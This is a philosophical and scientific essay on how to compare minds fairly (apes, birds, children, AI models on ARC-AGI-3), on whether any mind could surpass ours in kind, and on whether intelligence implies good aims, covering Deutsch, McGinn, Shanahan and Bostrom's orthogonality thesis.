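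One reply is that the apes did as well as the children on the physical tests, so strange surroundings alone can't explain their low social scores. This is good evidence against the idea that the apes were generally frightened or distracted, but working with an unfamiliar species may matter more when the task is to interpret its gestures.

In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues compared apes raised in ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes raised among people who communicated with them constantly. The apes raised among people did better overall, especially at communication, and their results were very similar to those already reported for children of two and a half. The 2007 study therefore supports a claim about how sanctuary apes and German toddlers perform with a human tester. It is much weaker evidence about what apes could learn to do, and no evidence about how adult apes compare with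 adult humans.

### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species on two problems, which *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it to another. Searching in the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder to get food from inside. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one. Reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall counted as an error.

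Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted the results better than any other factor examined. But the sample was mostly mammals. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, tested three species from the crow family on the cylinder. The ravens made no errors, the jackdaws were right 97% of the time and the New Caledonian crows 92%, matching great apes, whose brains are many times larger. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size still predicted performance among the birds. Birds have more neurons per gram of brain than primates do, so volume may be the wrong measure for comparing such distantly related groups.

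A reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025), found that monkeys and apes were the only group to score above chance on the problem with the moved food. The link between brain size and performance also held only among them. However, only three bird species had been tested on that problem, so their failure to beat chance as a group is weak evidence about birds in general.

It is also unclear what the cylinder task measures. Parrots are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is what most people mean by self-control. Yet *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* reports that four parrot species did much worse than the crows, though they improved quickly with practice. Jayden van Horik and colleagues found in 2018 that pheasants did better at one transparent obstacle if they had already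 encountered another kind. So a bird that hits the wall may lack restraint, or it may not have learned how transparent objects behave.

The tests let us rank species by how often they reach round a clear tube on their first few tries. To rank them by self-control, we would also need to know how familiar each species was with clear barriers, and whether the species that did well with the tube also did well at other tests of restraint. The parrot results suggest that they may not.

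### Ayumu's memory for numbers

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory test. Six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee or student had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students were both right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, the students' accuracy fell to about 40% while Ayumu's stayed near 80%.

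Ayumu had practised for a long time, unlike the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that, with practice, two people matched Ayumu's accuracy at the shortest exposure. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) also trained two students, who became substantially better than Ayumu.

The results after training refute the claim that Ayumu's memory was beyond human reach, but they do not show that people have better memories than chimpanzees. Ayumu was an outstanding chimpanzee (his mother did worse than he did) and the two students were willing to practise, so neither he nor they can represent their species. Giving Ayumu and the students equal practice would not have made the comparison fair either, because the students had been reading numerals since childhood, whereas Ayumu had to learn their order.

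### Firestone's rules for comparing humans and machines

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people who compare humans with machines should take the same precautions. When a program made a mistake no person would make, researchers had often concluded that it sees differently from us. Firestone replied that the program may have faced different constraints, and he suggested three ways to make comparisons fairer.

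Researchers can compare a machine with people more fairly by giving it similar limits. An image-recognition program can detect details in a picture that are too faint for human eyes, so changing those details may fool the program without affecting people. Before concluding that the program understands objects less well than people do, researchers could blur its input to match the limits of human vision.

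Researchers can also place the same kinds of limits on people as on machines. Image-labelling programs have to choose from a fixed list, so they can't answer "static" when a pattern looks like television static. Some have given seemingly absurd labels, such as "school bus" or "baseball", to patterns that look like static or abstract art. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar restriction by asking them to guess which label a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label much more often than chance would predict, so they could see some of the resemblance it had responded to.

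Firestone's third suggestion is to fit the task to each subject, even if the tests then look different. Developmental psychologists do this when they measure how long a baby looks at a surprising event instead of asking what the baby expected. Beck did it when he raised the gibbons' strings. It is difficult to change only what is irrelevant to the ability being tested. Raising a string leaves the problem the same, but drawing an arrow on the correct string would change it.

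### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed it, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves.

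With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
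| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher on the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none" than on the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. So its lower scores came mostly from a lack of continuity between moves. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

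ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives every model the same simple interface. It is therefore the right choice for comparing Astra with Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness with Astra's 99.9% on the adapter. This repeats the mistake of comparing a practised chimpanzee with unpractised students, because it credits the player with an advantage that came from the test conditions. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra still led by about 55 points.

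The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and don't have to rely only on notes between moves. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games even under those conditions. It may be right, but we should ask how well people would do under the same conditions before we call the result a comparison with human intelligence.

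A third setup instead gave Astra an unfair advantage by letting it write and run its own programs, which it used to build maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, and it credits the results to the model and its tools together.

The human baseline also needs checking. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. This leaves out everyone who gave up or ran out of time, so it probably overstates how well the typical person does. At maximum reasoning on the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, a result made more impressive by the high baseline. Had Astra fallen slightly short, the same baseline could have made it look worse than most people when it was not. Similarly, the statement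 that humans can solve all the games does not mean that any one person solved them all.

### Does intelligence belong to the agent alone?

One could say that the adapter revealed an ability Astra already had, or that Astra and the adapter together form a more capable system. Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend the second view in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone.

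The argument by Barack and Jaegle starts from a simple circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket are together disposed to light any bulb screwed into the socket. This disposition belongs to the whole circuit, because no two of the parts have it without the third. Barack and Jaegle then imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. Notto finds his way round Manhattan with a notebook. Otto has no notebook, but he eventually reaches his museum because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way. They conclude that the navigator is the man together with his notebook and his streets.

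An obvious objection is that a plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, yet carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle answer that we should count only what matters for particular types of task. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so oxygen is a background condition, whereas his notebook helps specifically with navigation. They admit that this test won't settle every case.

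They conclude that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that no single scale can measure different agents in different contexts. They illustrate this with Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated factory. George's factory makes far better tools with less effort. George would beat Fred on a modern aptitude test but do badly on a test of the skills that Fred's world requires. Raising both men in George's world would not show who is more intelligent, because Fred owed his success partly to traits, such as a willingness to submit to a long apprenticeship, that might not help him there.

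The case shows that we can't judge George by his factory's output, but we may still be able to separate his contribution from the factory's. The factory runs less efficiently when he stops paying attention, so the drop in output is some measure of his contribution. We could also train Fred to push the buttons and see whether the output rises. ARC Prize made both kinds of comparison by running one model on two harnesses and different models on the same harness.

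We can also accept that performance depends on context without making the context part of what is intelligent. A key has the power to open my front door only if it fits the lock, so a locksmith could remove that power by changing the lock. But the power still belongs to the key. Some philosophers call dispositions like this extrinsic. If intelligence is similar, "Astra is good at ARC-AGI-3 when it keeps its reasoning" describes Astra, as long as we include the condition.

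Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons once we fix a context and a measure. They say, for instance, that Otto would be more intelligent at navigating with a notebook than without one. Their view allows most of the comparisons researchers want to make, but it rules out treating one result as an agent's intelligence in general. It also gives us a reason to try several contexts. If one agent leads in all of them, its lead does not depend on which of them we choose. If different agents lead in different contexts, we should report which agent leads in each.

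### The measure of all minds

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has tried to find a way to report results that can be compared across tests. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) proposes a universal psychometrics that would cover people, other animals, machines and combinations of them. He distinguishes testing for a task, such as chess, from testing for an ability, such as spatial reasoning, which many tasks require. An ability should be measured by how difficult a problem a mind can solve. That difficulty should depend on the problem itself, for example on how much computation it takes to find a solution, and not on how many other test-takers fail.

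In 2011 he and his colleagues had found that a single total score can be badly misleading. They gave people and a simple learning program the same test, loosely based on Legg-Hutter intelligence and set in a series of small environments. The two scored about equally well, though nobody thought the program was as intelligent as a person.

His later work with a large group of collaborators rates what each question demands on 18 scales. It appeared as a preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and in *Nature* the following year. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, because a model may have memorised a common question and anyone can make a mistake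 in a long one. Levels on each scale run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

The language model GPT-4o used written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings of a sample of these questions agreed well with the consensus of five human raters. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plotted how often it answered correctly at each level, leaving out questions that demanded more on some other scale. The ability score is the level at which a smooth curve through these points falls to 50%. A model with an ability of 4.3 should get about half of the questions at that level right, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones.

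The score is meant to stay the same when the test changes. One of Meta's Llama models answered 62% of nearly 3,800 natural science questions correctly, which gave it a score of 4.3 for knowledge of the subject. If we repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times in the test, the share it answered correctly would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its score.

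### What the profiles explain

A profile can explain why one model gets very different results on tests that supposedly measure the same thing. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems and 13.3% on a set of hard Olympiad problems. Its abilities on three reasoning scales were all between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical school problem required no more than level 2 on any of these scales, while a typical problem in the hard Olympiad set required about 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 61.8% on an easier Olympiad set and 59.1% on a set of science questions, which required less reasoning but also required specialist knowledge.

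The demand levels also show what benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions required that ability at level 2 or higher on average and varied enough in difficulty. They called it specific if its average demand on every unrelated ability was below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific. One set of medical calculation questions, for instance, mainly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a long passage.

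The profiles are useful for prediction too. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate, from the demands of a question, whether that model would get it right. Given a random question the model got right and a random one it got wrong, the programs rated success as more likely on the first an average of 84% of the time for familiar kinds of question, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would achieve 50%. A language model trained on the text of the questions predicted equally well for familiar kinds of question, but its predictions got worse more quickly as the questions became less familiar.

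The scales still depend on several human choices. The researchers picked them after rounds of discussion and required each one to make sense to people, so the scales would not measure an ability we have no word for. They also left out images, sound and movement, so no one could yet use the scales to compare a language model with a raven.

The levels also depend on people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to answer a question at level 3, and about one in 1,000 at level 4. This is meant to make level 4 in logic comparable to level 4 in history. But the researchers haven't checked these proportions, and one of their examples doesn't seem to fit. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. The researchers suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other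 minds, although most five-year-olds pass the test.

The researchers emphasise that a model's ability scores do not depend on which other models took the test. That is an advantage over the general factor, which can change when new models are added to the sample. But if the levels reflect how many people can answer, the scores still depend on a human population. They measure how well a machine handles what people find hard, which is useful but not quite Hernández-Orallo's original aim of deriving difficulty from the problem alone.

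### A procedure for judging

To compare two very different minds, we should first name the tasks and explain why we chose them. Parrots are good at waiting for a larger reward but poor at reaching round a transparent cylinder, so "self-control" is too vague to use as a task. A task such as "reaching round a transparent cylinder within ten tries" is narrow, but two researchers could agree on whether a bird had done it.

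Next we should equalise access and practice. Each subject has to be able to perceive the problem, make the required response and want the reward, and each needs a comparable chance to learn how the test works. Where full equality is impossible, as with a chimpanzee who has never been to school, we can vary the conditions and see how much the result changes. When a change of software raises a score from 62.7% to 99.9%, we learn that continuity was a large part of the problem. We should also test the people in the comparison under the same restrictions, because we tend to overestimate how well they would do.

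We should then report a separate result for each ability, along with the conditions that produced it. An average would hide Herrmann and colleagues' finding that the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children did far better on the social ones.

It makes sense to ask which mind is superior overall only after that, and the answer should hold under any change of weighting that a reasonable critic might propose. If a modest change puts the other mind ahead, we can report only the profile. In Herrmann's study, children and chimpanzees tied on average on the physical tests, and the children led by 38 points on the social ones, so the children come out ahead under any weighting that counts social skills at all. But in Russell's study, apes raised among people did about as well as children. The children's lead may therefore owe much to upbringing,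 which no choice of weights can correct for.

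## Could a mind surpass ours in kind and not only in degree?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a mind could far exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster or better than us at the things we can do.

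Adding more minds is often a poor substitute for having a better one. The guide points out that ten people looking for a fact on the internet would find it only a little sooner than one person. In the discussion below the guide, one reader claims, from his own unpublished count, that significant discoveries per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and he blames the way science is organised. Another reader, who had worked on graphene (sheets of carbon one atom thick), thinks the early experiments were easier.

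Only the third form sounds like a difference in kind, which in Adler's sense means having a capacity that we lack altogether. It is also the hardest to define. In the online encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This description doesn't explain what "qualitatively" means.

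Bostrom argues by analogy with animals. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a short description of Bostrom's book, attributes our dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. A chimpanzee with more time, or more chimpanzees to help it, would still not learn algebra. So perhaps some other mind has capabilities that our brains lack. One could object that we owe our success to pooling knowledge in large societies, but Bostrom points to the skills of isolated bands of hunter-gatherers.

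He also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so all three might achieve the same things in the long run. But a mind can build another without having its abilities. The people who write the best chess programs can't play as well as their programs do.

### What a millionfold speed-up achieves

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines a mind ten thousand times faster than ours, to which a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours, though an hour and a quarter would be more accurate, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre. Waiting a day for the result of an experiment would feel to this mind like 27 years.

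How much the extra speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

| As the problem grows, the work grows | Largest problem after a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| in proportion to its size | 1,000,000 times as large |
| with the square of its size | 1,000 times as large |
| by doubling with each extra unit | about 20 units larger |

The last row follows because doubling something 20 times multiplies it by 1,048,576. A person who tries to solve a puzzle by checking one combination of yes-or-no choices every second can get through every combination of 30 choices in 50 years. A mind a million times faster could check every combination of 50 choices in the same time, but handling 20 more choices is hardly a new kind of intelligence.

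Reading is closer to the first row. A lawyer can't read every judgment ever published, but a mind a million times faster could, and it might notice connections that no human lawyer would live long enough to find. The faster mind would then have an ability that we lack in practice, although the only underlying difference would be speed. Adler would call this a superficial difference in kind.

### The gap between humans and other animals

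Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". He argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much larger than the gap between an ape and a human, yet countless intermediate species fill the larger gap.

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that humans evolved from other animals and that many animals have impressive minds. Scrub jays, for example, remember what food they hid, where and when they hid it, and which other birds were watching. But they think only humans can reason about relations between relations. Even a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.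 To do this, the child has to separate the roles of animal and home from the particular things that fill them.

Some experiments seem to show animals doing something similar. An animal that sees the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed versions of this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without any idea of sameness, by choosing the display that is about as varied as the first.

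A 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues supports this explanation. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons, which were either all alike or all different. The researchers then reduced the first display to two icons. This made little difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but no better than chance when they were different.

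Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains this pattern. It is 0 bits for any number of identical icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 4 bits for 16 different icons. If the baboons were judging variety, two different icons would have seemed much closer to "same" than 16 did. People are also sensitive to variety, but most count any difference as "different".

Penn and colleagues don't think language alone explains the human ability. Some people with almost no grammar can still reason about causes and other people's thoughts, and some patients with dementia lose the ability to combine relations while their language remains largely normal.

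The journal published the paper with replies from other researchers. *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008), a blog post about the debate, reports that most of the replies vigorously opposed the paper, and that several cited evidence that dolphins and birds reason flexibly about relations. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might reason better about relations if they first had the kinds of experience that prepare children for it. In 2015 he and Anna Smirnova's group in Moscow reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical items, then matched pairs by their relation without further training. Penn and colleagues could still say that the crows were judging how varied the items in each pair were, but the result shows how much an animal's earlier experience can matter.

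Thomas Suddendorf replies in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) that the gap looks sharp because all our closest relatives have died out. If Neanderthals and earlier hominids were still alive, we might see a series of small steps. That would suggest that many differences in degree produced our abilities, though it would not show that living apes have them. Penn and colleagues say that humans and other animals differ in the "degree" to which their minds work like a system of symbols, so they may be closer to Darwin's view than their title suggests.

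Even if we have a capacity that apes lack, there may be no further step of the same kind above us. Learning to read is a great step, but someone who can read any sentence doesn't need a new ability to read a longer book.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that humans have already taken the last such step. His argument, which he develops in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), goes roughly as follows:

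1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Brains and all other thinking things obey the laws of physics, and a universal computer can simulate any physical system. So whatever another mind does is a computation that a universal computer could also carry out.
3. Humans are universal explainers, which means that they can understand anything that any mind can understand.
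4. So another mind could exceed us only in speed and memory, and we can add both by using computers.

Deutsch supports the third step by pointing out that a small change can make a limited system universal. A script with a separate sign for each word needs a new sign for every new word, but an alphabet of a few dozen letters can spell them all. He thinks our ancestors crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations. He also argues that believing in things no human could ever explain is like believing in the supernatural, because if such things affected the rest of the world, we couldn't fully explain that either.

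The first step is a mathematical result, but it applies to humans only if we ignore our limited memory and time. Steinhart argues that a human being is a machine with a fixed, finite number of possible states, so nobody could run every program in their head. Pencil and paper provide more memory, but a person working at one step a second would still need more than a lifetime to carry out the several billion steps an ordinary laptop completes in a second.

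The second step is a widely held assumption about physics. It would be false if a brain or any other physical system could do something that no ordinary computer can, but nobody has found such a system.

Kelly, who denies that humans have general-purpose minds, would reject the third step. That step also doesn't follow from the first two, because a home computer with enough memory can run any program too but doesn't explain anything.

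### Running a program and understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write sensible answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that the man doesn't understand a word of the conversation. If the book contained the program of a superior mind, we could follow it for thousands of years and write down that mind's discoveries without understanding any of them.

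A common reply to Searle is that the man and the book together form a system that does understand Chinese. This reply wouldn't help Deutsch, because the superior mind would then be the whole system, and the person following the rules would be only a part of it, like a neuron in a brain.

Deutsch's better defence is that we can break an explanation into steps small enough for a person to follow. We can also invent concepts that replace many steps with one. Once we have the concept of a prime number, for instance, we don't have to spell out its definition each time.

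But a person can follow every step of a proof without grasping the whole. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to find out whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. We can do it for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, so a person could check any line of it but nobody could read it all. It also gives no simple reason why the limit is 7,824.

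Some long proofs may yet be shortened, but logicians have shown that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If understanding means holding many ideas in mind at once, a mind that could hold millions might understand something we can only check line by line. A computer's memory wouldn't give us that understanding, since storing a proof on a disk doesn't bring it all to mind. Deutsch could still call this a difference in memory, but the other mind would understand something we don't.

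### Truths that we could never understand

The philosopher Colin McGinn also rejects Deutsch's third step. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a truth if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that truth. A rat can't understand what an electron is, and more time to think wouldn't help. McGinn sees no reason why humans should be the first animals without such limits.

McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain, and our senses show us the brain but not its experiences. The new concepts we form to explain what we see in the brain are concepts of more physical things. He concludes that an ordinary natural link connects brains and experiences, but that neither introspection nor the senses could ever give us the concept of it.

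In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) quotes McGinn's complaint about "the monotonous recurrence of the same unsatisfactory alternatives" in debates about the mind. This recurrence is weak evidence that the problem is closed to human minds, since mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it.

A more basic objection is that we could never identify a truth that is closed to us. To say which truth it was, we would have to state it, and if we could state it, we would already have the concepts needed to understand it. McGinn can answer that we can point to a truth without understanding it, as someone who reads no Greek can point to a sentence in a Greek book. For consciousness, we can use the phrase "whatever links the brain to experience". But pointing to the link doesn't show whether we could never understand it or just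 haven't discovered it yet.

Daniel Dennett added that a rat doesn't wonder about electrons, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough to ask it. This gives us some reason to hope we can answer it, though a child can also understand a question whose answer will always be too hard for her. So some truths may be beyond our understanding, but nobody has shown that any particular truth is.

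### A mind without our sense of self

Shanahan thinks consciousness puzzles us because of a habit of thought, not because we lack a concept. Anyone who can distinguish how things seem from how they are can start to wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything might be an illusion. Only "I think" still seems certain. The thinker then seems to be a separate inner subject, and we start to ask how it relates to the brain and whether it would survive if we copied the brain into a computer. On Shanahan's view, these questions have no answers to discover. But almost nobody can stop asking them, because evolution gave us a strong sense of self that helped our ancestors survive.

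A mind with a different history might surpass ours in kind. Shanahan adapts the philosopher John Campbell's idea of intelligent creatures that often split in two and merge with one another. When one splits, each half inherits all its memories. In Shanahan's version, they stay whole long enough to complete a train of thought. They could do science and wonder whether everything is an illusion. But they would be more likely to conclude "there is thought" than "I think", and asking which of them had survived would make little sense to them. Shanahan notes that living like this would be easier for programs than for animals, because digital memories are easy to copy and combine.

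Such a mind would still need to tell itself apart from other things. Otherwise, if it were following a trail of spilled sugar round a supermarket, it could not realise that the sugar was coming from its own trolley. Shanahan says it would keep this practical ability and lose only the idea of a self whose survival is a deep further fact.

Shanahan calls this perhaps the only meaningful idea we can form of a mind beyond the limits of ours. Such a mind would certainly differ in kind from ours, but it is less clear that it would be more intelligent. Shanahan says that the change doesn't depend on intelligence, and that a machine no cleverer than us might make it. If McGinn is right, the machine would also have stopped asking a question that has an answer, which would be a loss. Shanahan adds that a mind without a strong sense of self might not want to improve itself or create successors, so a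 series of ever more intelligent machines could end with it.

### Machines that finish infinitely many steps

Steinhart imagines minds much further from ours. He arranges possible machines in a hierarchy. Machines with a finite number of states are at the bottom, and he thinks humans are among them. Turing machines are above them, with unlimited memory, but they complete only finitely many steps in any finite time. Accelerating machines are higher still. They take half a second for the first step, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on, so they complete infinitely many steps in one second.

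Such a machine could settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, by checking each even number in turn. It could also work out, for every ordinary program, whether it ever stops, which Alan Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do. Its advantage would come entirely from speed, but no ordinary computer could match it, however fast. So when Deutsch says that other minds could exceed us only in speed, he has to mean a finite increase in speed. Physics seems to support this restriction, because the energy in a system limits how many steps it can take in a second.

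Accelerating machines have limits too. Suppose one of them could determine, for every accelerating machine, whether it ever stops. We could then build a second machine that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. The first machine would be wrong about the second, so only a stronger kind of machine could answer the question for all accelerating machines. The same argument applies to the stronger kind, so the hierarchy continues upwards, much like the sequence of theories in which each adds the claim that the previous one is consistent.

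Steinhart says he doesn't know whether the hierarchy has a top, but he tends to think it does. He calls the minds at the top Absolute Minds. They would all have the same abilities, and each could do anything any possible machine can do. He argues by analogy with the ordinals, numbers that continue past infinity. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on without end. Mathematicians can still speak of the collection of all the ordinals, which is above every one of them.

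This analogy seems to count against Steinhart. The collection of all the ordinals isn't an ordinal, because if it were, we could add one and get a larger ordinal. Likewise, whatever stood above all the machines would not be a machine, and no machine would be at the top. Steinhart could answer that an Absolute Mind need not be a machine in the ordinary sense, but he would then have to say what makes it a mind.

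### How could we recognise a greater mind?

A lesser mind can sometimes confirm that another mind has a capacity it lacks itself. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks a friend which he did. If she were guessing, the chance that she would be right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If she is right that often, and he has made sure that she isn't relying on a scratch on one ball or the look on his face, he will know that she can see a difference between the balls that he can't.

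Computer scientists have extended this idea to reasoning. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on the work of several others, proved that a fairly weak computer can check the answers to a large class of very hard problems by asking a more powerful one random questions. These problems include working out who would win certain board games if both sides played perfectly. The weak computer can check the answer with near certainty without learning how to play well.

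A mind that finds a result we can check but couldn't have found ourselves doesn't necessarily differ from ours in kind. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 multiplied by 761,838,257,287. Anyone could check this in a few minutes with pencil and paper, but he said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. His colleagues could have found them too, given enough time.

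Failing to follow someone's reasoning for a while is also weak evidence that their mind surpasses ours in kind. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas without proofs. Hardy said some of them defeated him completely. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of Ramanujan's results, so his mind wasn't beyond theirs in kind.

Better evidence would be a long series of results, on problems we had chosen, that we could check but not reproduce, even with plenty of time, computers and help from other people. We would also have to be unable to follow the other mind's explanations, however patiently it taught us. A large enough difference in degree could look the same to us, so we should also test how we do with more time. If our results keep improving, the difference is probably one of degree. If they stay at chance, as the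 baboons' did with two different icons, we may lack the capacity altogether. Wasserman's point about experience would still apply, because we might do better after a different education.

Some kinds of superiority would be harder to confirm. If one of Steinhart's minds told us Goldbach's conjecture was false, it could give us an even number that isn't the sum of two primes, and we could check it. If it told us the conjecture was true because it had tried every number, we would have to trust it. A long record of correct answers would help, but an ordinary machine could have stored any finite list of them in advance.

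A mind that claimed to understand consciousness could earn some trust by predicting which patients under anaesthetic would later report having been awake. Shanahan's kind of mind might be the hardest to recognise because it would be silent about metaphysics. As he points out, young children are silent about it too, because they have never thought about it.

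## Is a more intelligent mind better, or owed more?

Even if a mind could solve every problem we gave it, we might not know whether it wished us well. Augustine's bad angels had great ability but bad aims. Other philosophers have argued that a mind with a flawless intellect would also have a flawless will.

### Would a perfect intellect want what is good?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. Someone who takes a small pleasure now at the cost of a large pain later has misjudged their sizes, as we misjudge the size of distant objects. A person who could measure good and bad accurately would always choose the better course. Aristotle objected that this plainly conflicts with experience, since people often do what they know is bad for them. But his objection is weaker against a perfect mind, because we wouldn't expect such a mind to share the defect of a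 smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing she wouldn't.

Immanuel Kant thought that the moral law comes from reason itself and therefore binds every rational being. We experience it as a command because we also have desires that pull against it. A holy will, such as God's, would have no such desires, so it would do what is right without needing to be told that it ought to. The philosopher Michael Smith put a related idea more cautiously in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he argued that the right act is the one we would all want done if we were fully rational, which includes being well informed and having desires that fit together. This assumes that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things.

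The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses two principles that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found evident. The first is that, from the point of view of the universe, no one person's good matters more than anyone else's. The second is that "as a rational being" he is bound to aim at good generally. If rationality requires this, a perfect reasoner would work for everyone's benefit. Thomas Nagel accepts the first principle but doubts the second. A mind could recognise that, from the universe's point of view, another person's good matters as much as its own, and still have reason to put its own projects first because it has its own life to live.

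David Hume thought we can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. He wrote in 1739 that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends a similar claim, the orthogonality thesis, which says that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal (something a mind wants for its own sake). The name compares intelligence and final goals to the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles. An extremely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

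A chess program shows why it is plausible that great intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. The program chooses moves by searching for positions with high scores. If we reversed the scores, it would search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, makes the same point with AIXI, which maximises whatever reward we give it. He argues that this is also true of real machines.

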